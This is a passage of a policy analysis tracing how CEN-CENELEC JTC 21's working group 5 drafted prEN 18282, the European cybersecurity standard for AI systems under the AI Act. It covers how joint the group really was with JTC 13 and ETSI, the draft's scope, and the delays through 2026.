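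On 5 February 2024 both sides gave presentations at ETSI's conference on AI. In *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024), CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's officers listed WG 5 under its full title, "Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems". They also asked how to produce solid harmonised standards in two years instead of the usual three to five. One answer was to "involve experts from other technical committees", such as JTC 13. Others were to adopt or adapt international standards, collaborate with ETSI and build on research.

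JTC 21's 2022 business plan estimated that a European standard takes three to five years, but M/593 allowed less than two. An expert who already knows how to write a security requirement can save a group months of learning. However, the officers were talking about all of JTC 21's standards and did not give this as the reason for WG 5. The argument is also stronger for borrowing experts than for sharing control. Three organisations would have had to approve every standard from a fully joint body with ETSI, which could easily have taken more time than the extra expertise saved.

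JTC 13's experts were also busy. CEN-CENELEC JTC 13 reported that by March 2024 another of its groups, WG 8, had held about 480 hours of meetings and received more than 3,000 comments on its drafts, and that it planned another 50 hours of meetings in the following eight weeks. An expert from WG 8 would have had little time left for JTC 21, which was a practical obstacle to a joint group however much both committees wanted one.

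Markus Mueck, who chaired ETSI's board and its coordination group on AI, described ETSI's side. Mueck (2024), in *Cooperation between ETSI and JTC21*, called the collaboration close and gave three examples:

- ETSI took part in JTC 21's meetings under a collaboration agreement.
- ETSI experts took part in JTC 21's working groups.
- ETSI recommended documents of its own for JTC 21 to cite.

Mueck did not mention WG 5 or any shared group. The arrangement he described resembles mode 4, in which ETSI contributes but does not vote on the result. Most of the subjects he named were also not ones a cybersecurity standard would cover. In a formal liaison statement in 2023, ETSI's Securing AI group had asked JTC 21 to cite the group's report on transparency and take account of a draft on tracing AI models. The further opportunities Mueck listed were again traceability and transparency, along with JTC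 21's planned framework for trustworthiness.

The wording about JTC 13 was looser still after JTC 21's plenary of 12 to 16 February. The March issue of the newsletter reported that WG 5 would begin with ISO/IEC 27090, a draft international guide to security threats against AI, and discuss technical solutions to AI-specific vulnerabilities. It added: "Liaison will be made with CEN CENELEC JTC13 on cybersecurity." There would have been little need for a liaison if JTC 13 had been sharing the group. The civil society newsletter was summarising a week of meetings and may have used "liaison" loosely, but this is the most direct statement from the period about how the two committees would work together.

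The chair of JTC 21 later chose a middle term, describing WG 5 in slides of 8 May 2025 as working "in collaboration with ETSI, ENISA and CEN-CENELEC JTC13" (Hallensleben, 2025). ENISA is an EU agency and does not issue European standards, so it could not have been a joint owner of the group as another committee might. Its inclusion fits broad cooperation better than formal joint ownership.

### Reasons that nobody stated

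The only purpose stated for WG 5 in *Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems*, the group's entry from the German standards body DIN, is to "explore ways and means" of meeting AI's specific cybersecurity needs. The strongest case for a joint group is that it prevents duplicate work, but no officer is known to have made that case for WG 5. The subject fell within the scope of both committees, and either could have started a standard on it. With liaison alone, each committee learns of the other's draft only once it exists, and by then both have experts and national members who want to keep their own text. A shared group would have had them work on one text from the start. Bezombes and colleagues had warned against such duplication two months before Bezombes announced the joint group, so it was very likely on his mind.

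ETSI's exclusion from M/593 may have been another reason. Inviting ETSI to a joint group a few months before the work programme was due would have shown the Commission that CEN and CENELEC were serious about using ETSI's work, and would have given ETSI a part in work it had expected to share. The timing fits, but neither Bezombes nor Mueck is known to have said so. This reason would have justified giving ETSI's experts seats in the group, but not giving ETSI a vote on the standard.

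## What the registers and the draft standard show

WG 5 sent its draft out for public comment in May 2026, two and a half years after JTC 21 created the group. The draft, the registers that list it and an account by the group's convenor show how much of the 2023 plan was carried out.

### The five working groups of JTC 21

Cybersecurity is the only one of the request's ten areas with its own JTC 21 working group. The table below combines information from the December 2025 JTC 21 newsletter and a 2026 list of standards from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website.

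| Group | Title | Task | Main standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Strategic Advisory Group | Advises on strategy and looks for gaps and overlaps between the other groups' drafts | Technical report 18347 (overview of the AI Act standards) |
| WG 2 | Operational aspects | How providers manage risk and quality and show conformity | prEN 18228 (risk management), EN 18286 (quality management), conformity assessment framework |
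| WG 3 | Engineering aspects | Data and methods for evaluating systems | Standard on datasets, prEN 18283 (bias), prEN 18281 (computer vision) |
| WG 4 | Foundational and societal aspects | Trustworthiness, ethics and effects on society | prEN 18229 (logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness) |
| WG 5 | Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems | Protecting AI systems against attacks | prEN 18282 (cybersecurity) |

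WG 5 has only one standard to write, prEN 18282, but it depends on several others. The group's convenor, Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, describes this in her profile on the website of StandICT.eu, a programme that funds standards experts. She contributed to JTC 21's drafts on risk management, quality management, accuracy and robustness because of their "interplay and dependencies" with prEN 18282.

Risk management is the closest link. Under prEN 18282, a provider identifies cybersecurity risks and then deals with them in its overall risk management process, which WG 2 describes in a separate draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2*, providers must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but WG 2 does not specify the acceptable levels. A provider judging whether its remaining risk of data poisoning is low enough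 will therefore need both standards and will still have to set the threshold itself.

Seyerlein-Klug doesn't explain the other links, but they are easy to infer. A provider's quality management system determines who carries out security tests and who keeps the records. Accuracy matters because a provider must know how well a model normally performs to notice that an attack has made it worse. Robustness and security tests differ in whether the disturbance is accidental or deliberate, so two groups could easily set different requirements for almost the same test.

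WG 5 had finished its discussions with the other groups by November 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, but the other drafts were still changing. In December WG 2 was finishing its review of more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the risk management draft. Accuracy and robustness shared one part of prEN 18229 that autumn but later became two parts.

The drafts on cybersecurity and risk management still differ on whom they protect. WG 2's risk management draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is explicitly not for managing risks to organisations. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), includes the AI Act's definition of risk but adds a separate term, "cybersecurity risk for AI systems". WG 5 adapted the definition of this term from the Cyber Resilience Act, and a note based on ISO/IEC 27000 connects it with harm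 "to an organization".

If someone manipulates a recruitment tool so that it rejects applicants from one town, those applicants lose their chance of a job, but the company using the tool may lose very little. WG 5 acknowledges in the introduction that attacks can harm fundamental rights, so the note was probably carried over from information security standards rather than chosen deliberately. It still has the same problem that JTC 21 members saw in ISO/IEC 42001.

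### The convenor and the work item

Seyerlein-Klug works for the German company neurocat. She also leads the cybersecurity part of the German mirror group, which collects German comments on the draft her European group wrote.

WG 5 started with a gap report, which evidently compared existing standards with the AI Act's requirements, and then proposed a new standard. The proposal, BSI's *NWIP Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, refers to the March 2024 version of the AI Act, so WG 5 cannot have completed it before then. DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, gives 2 October 2024 as the start date of work item JT021029.

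By then WG 5 had existed for almost eleven months, and less than seven months remained until the M/593 deadline. WG 5 therefore had almost no chance of meeting the deadline, even if the drafting had gone smoothly.

The drafting did not go smoothly. Seyerlein-Klug says the "diverse structure of experts and knowledge" in JTC 21 and WG 5 makes efficient work very difficult, and considers this the main challenge. In slides for EU governments in September 2025, JTC 21's secretariat noted that many of the experts who had joined were new to writing standards (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). At JTC 21's plenary in November, the Commission attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise.

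A group that combines machine learning and security specialists first has to agree on what ordinary words mean. Security specialists often use "control" for any protective measure, but in prEN 18282 it means a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time. The terms and definitions take up about nine pages of the draft, compared with about twelve for the measures against attacks.

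### How joint the group is

The group's title is the clearest sign of a joint arrangement. *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* (Hallensleben, 2025) also describes WG 5 as collaborating with ETSI, ENISA and JTC 13. Seyerlein-Klug reports close collaboration with JTC 13 and with SC 42 and SC 27, the international committees for AI and information security. She says its purpose is to collect information about existing standards and those under development. Ordinary liaison has the same purpose, so her account is evidence of regular contact between the committees but not of shared control.

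JTC 21 is the only recorded owner of prEN 18282. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry, lists JTC 21 as the technical committee and WG 5 as the drafting group. The draft's foreword names JTC 21, WG 5 and the Danish secretariat, but not JTC 13, ETSI or ENISA. The foreword of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft from WG 4, names only the committee and its secretariat. The prEN 18282 foreword therefore mentions no partner even though it gives more detail about the draft's origin than the WG 4 foreword does.

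No known public decision or register entry from JTC 13 treats WG 5 as a shared group. This is weak evidence that the group is not shared, since JTC 13 could have agreed to share it without publishing anything. Register entries for JTC 13's own standards have the same form as the one for prEN 18282. For example, iTeh Standards' *prEN 40000-1-1* lists JTC 13 and its WG 9 for a vocabulary standard under the Cyber Resilience Act.

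A more useful comparison is the work programme for the Cyber Resilience Act, where CEN-CENELEC lists both an ETSI working group and JTC 13's WG 9 for a planned standard on web browsers. The standards organisations can evidently record a second body when it has a role in a project, but they do not appear to have done so for prEN 18282.

The German and British standards bodies also assign the draft to AI experts. In Germany it belongs to a group on AI applications. In Britain it belongs to the AI committee, ART/1, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. The British panel for JTC 13's work on the Cyber Resilience Act is part of a different committee, IST/33, according to BSI's *Special Working Group*. Security experts in these countries may still have commented on prEN 18282, but probably only if the AI experts consulted them or they followed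 the draft on their own.

According to Hallensleben's slides, ETSI contributes to JTC 21's standards under mode 4, and so without a vote. ETSI has also produced its own European standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. Following EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15(5), because the Commission did not address its AI requests to ETSI. A provider may now have to deal with two European standards on AI security, the kind of duplication Bezombes and his co-authors had warned about.

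A list of WG 5's members would be the best test of how closely it is tied to JTC 13. If a third of its experts also worked in JTC 13, the group could be joint in practice whatever the registers show. But the standards organisations do not have to disclose who takes part. A civil society organisation complained about this to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's notice *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*.

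The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps. Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had still asked the Commission for more transparency. If the standards organisations publish their experts' affiliations as a result, outsiders will be able to count how many came from JTC 13 and ETSI.

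### What the draft covers and what it leaves to others

The draft follows the order in which a provider would analyse a system. The provider first describes the relevant circumstances, such as where the system operates and which assets need protection. It then looks for vulnerabilities specific to AI, identifies the threats that could exploit them and determines which risks are relevant. The draft has measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack in Article 15(5). The provider tests whether the measures work, for example with simulated attacks, and documents the results. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another one and justify the choice in the technical documentation.

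WG 5 also had to interpret the law. Article 15(5) does not define "model flaws", but the draft describes them as exploitable weaknesses in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation. The draft also defines prompt injection, which the article does not name, as an attack in which someone hides or enters instructions that make a system act against its intended use. The clause on threats to generative AI is only about a page long and lacks the five kinds of measures that the draft sets out for other attacks.

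According to the introduction, conventional cybersecurity is "outside the scope of this document". WG 5 leaves the security of servers, networks and ordinary software to other standards and established practice. For example, WG 5's standard would help a company that uses AI to assess loan applications protect its training data against poisoning and stop outsiders from reconstructing that data from the system's answers. The company would need other standards or established practice for passwords, software updates and server configuration.

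WG 5's 2024 proposal quotes an earlier, wider version of the request, which still mentioned ICT infrastructure. The proposal dates this version to May 2022, but the quoted passage cites a Commission document of 15 September 2022, so it must come from a later text. WG 5 nevertheless based its own scope on the final AI Act, with a list of attacks specific to AI. The May 2026 draft repeats that scope almost word for word.

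The exclusion fits the division of labour between the two committees, but the boundary is hard to draw in practice. The draft defines one attack in which malicious code in a model file runs when someone loads the file. Defending against it may take both a machine learning specialist, who knows where such code can be hidden, and a security specialist, who knows how to isolate the computer that opens the file. The definition of model theft includes copying a model "through direct access", which could be an ordinary break-in. The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk also includes weaknesses in the supporting infrastructure, although the introduction excludes conventional security requirements for that infrastructure.

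This may cause difficulties when the Commission assesses the standard, because M/613 requires full coverage of Article 15(5), which includes conventional cybersecurity. The draft has no normative references, so a provider could follow it without applying any other standard and still neglect the security of its servers. Unless WG 5 adds requirements, a provider will probably need another way to show conformity on conventional security.

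The Cyber Resilience Act provides such a route for AI systems that are also products with digital elements. JTC 13's WG 9 is writing standards for the Act. The first standard supporting it appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. JTC 21 and JTC 13 have thus divided the subject between separate documents, each with its own working group. This avoids much of the duplication that a joint group could have prevented, but providers have to work out how the documents fit together.

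### From the 2025 delays to December 2026

The register lists 27 August 2025 as WG 5's deadline for submitting the draft for Enquiry. When WG 5 missed it, most of JTC 21's other drafts for the AI Act were also late. In October 2025 the Technical Boards agreed on exceptional measures so that the standards would be available by the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN and CENELEC announced that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. CEN and CENELEC can also publish a standard without a Formal Vote if its Enquiry vote is positive. The Boards had already postponed new projects unrelated to the request.

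CEN and CENELEC did not name the six drafts in the announcement. The missed deadline makes prEN 18282 a plausible candidate, but WG 5 had already shared its draft with JTC 21's leadership and the Commission by November, so it may have been further along than some others. At least eight drafts for the request had not yet reached Enquiry at that time, so the six cannot be identified by elimination.

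The Commission's review then set WG 5 back. By December 2025, the Commission had identified several improvements that the draft needed before it could become a harmonised standard. The drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite and hoped to finish it before Christmas. WG 5 planned to work through comments on the new draft until the end of January. JTC 21's newsletter did not specify what the Commission had criticised.

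WG 5's draft entered Enquiry on 7 May 2026. A full 12-week Enquiry would have ended on 30 July, but national comment periods can end before the European one. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July as the deadline for public comments in Germany. ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the Serbian standards body's entry, gives 6 July as the date of the next enquiry stage. No result is known as of early December 2026. The register's planned publication date is 12 January 2027, slightly later than the Boards had wanted.

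The October measures also affect the influence of JTC 13's experts. If CEN and CENELEC skip the Formal Vote, the Enquiry is the only vote in which those experts can influence the result through their national bodies. CEN and CENELEC said that in such cases they would address Enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. JTC 21's calendar still includes meetings to resolve comments, so WG 5 may make some changes before publication, but a security expert who objects to the scope might have to wait for the second edition.

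EN 18286, WG 2's quality management standard, gives some idea of how long the remaining steps may take. Its Enquiry ended on 22 January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC announced its publication on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission decision citing it in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

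If prEN 18282 appears on 12 January and the Commission again needs about eleven weeks, providers could rely on it from around the end of March 2027. They would then have eight months before the first high-risk duties apply on 2 December 2027. This estimate may be optimistic because WG 5 had to rewrite its draft after the Commission's review, whereas WG 2 had agreed unanimously on its draft before the Enquiry.
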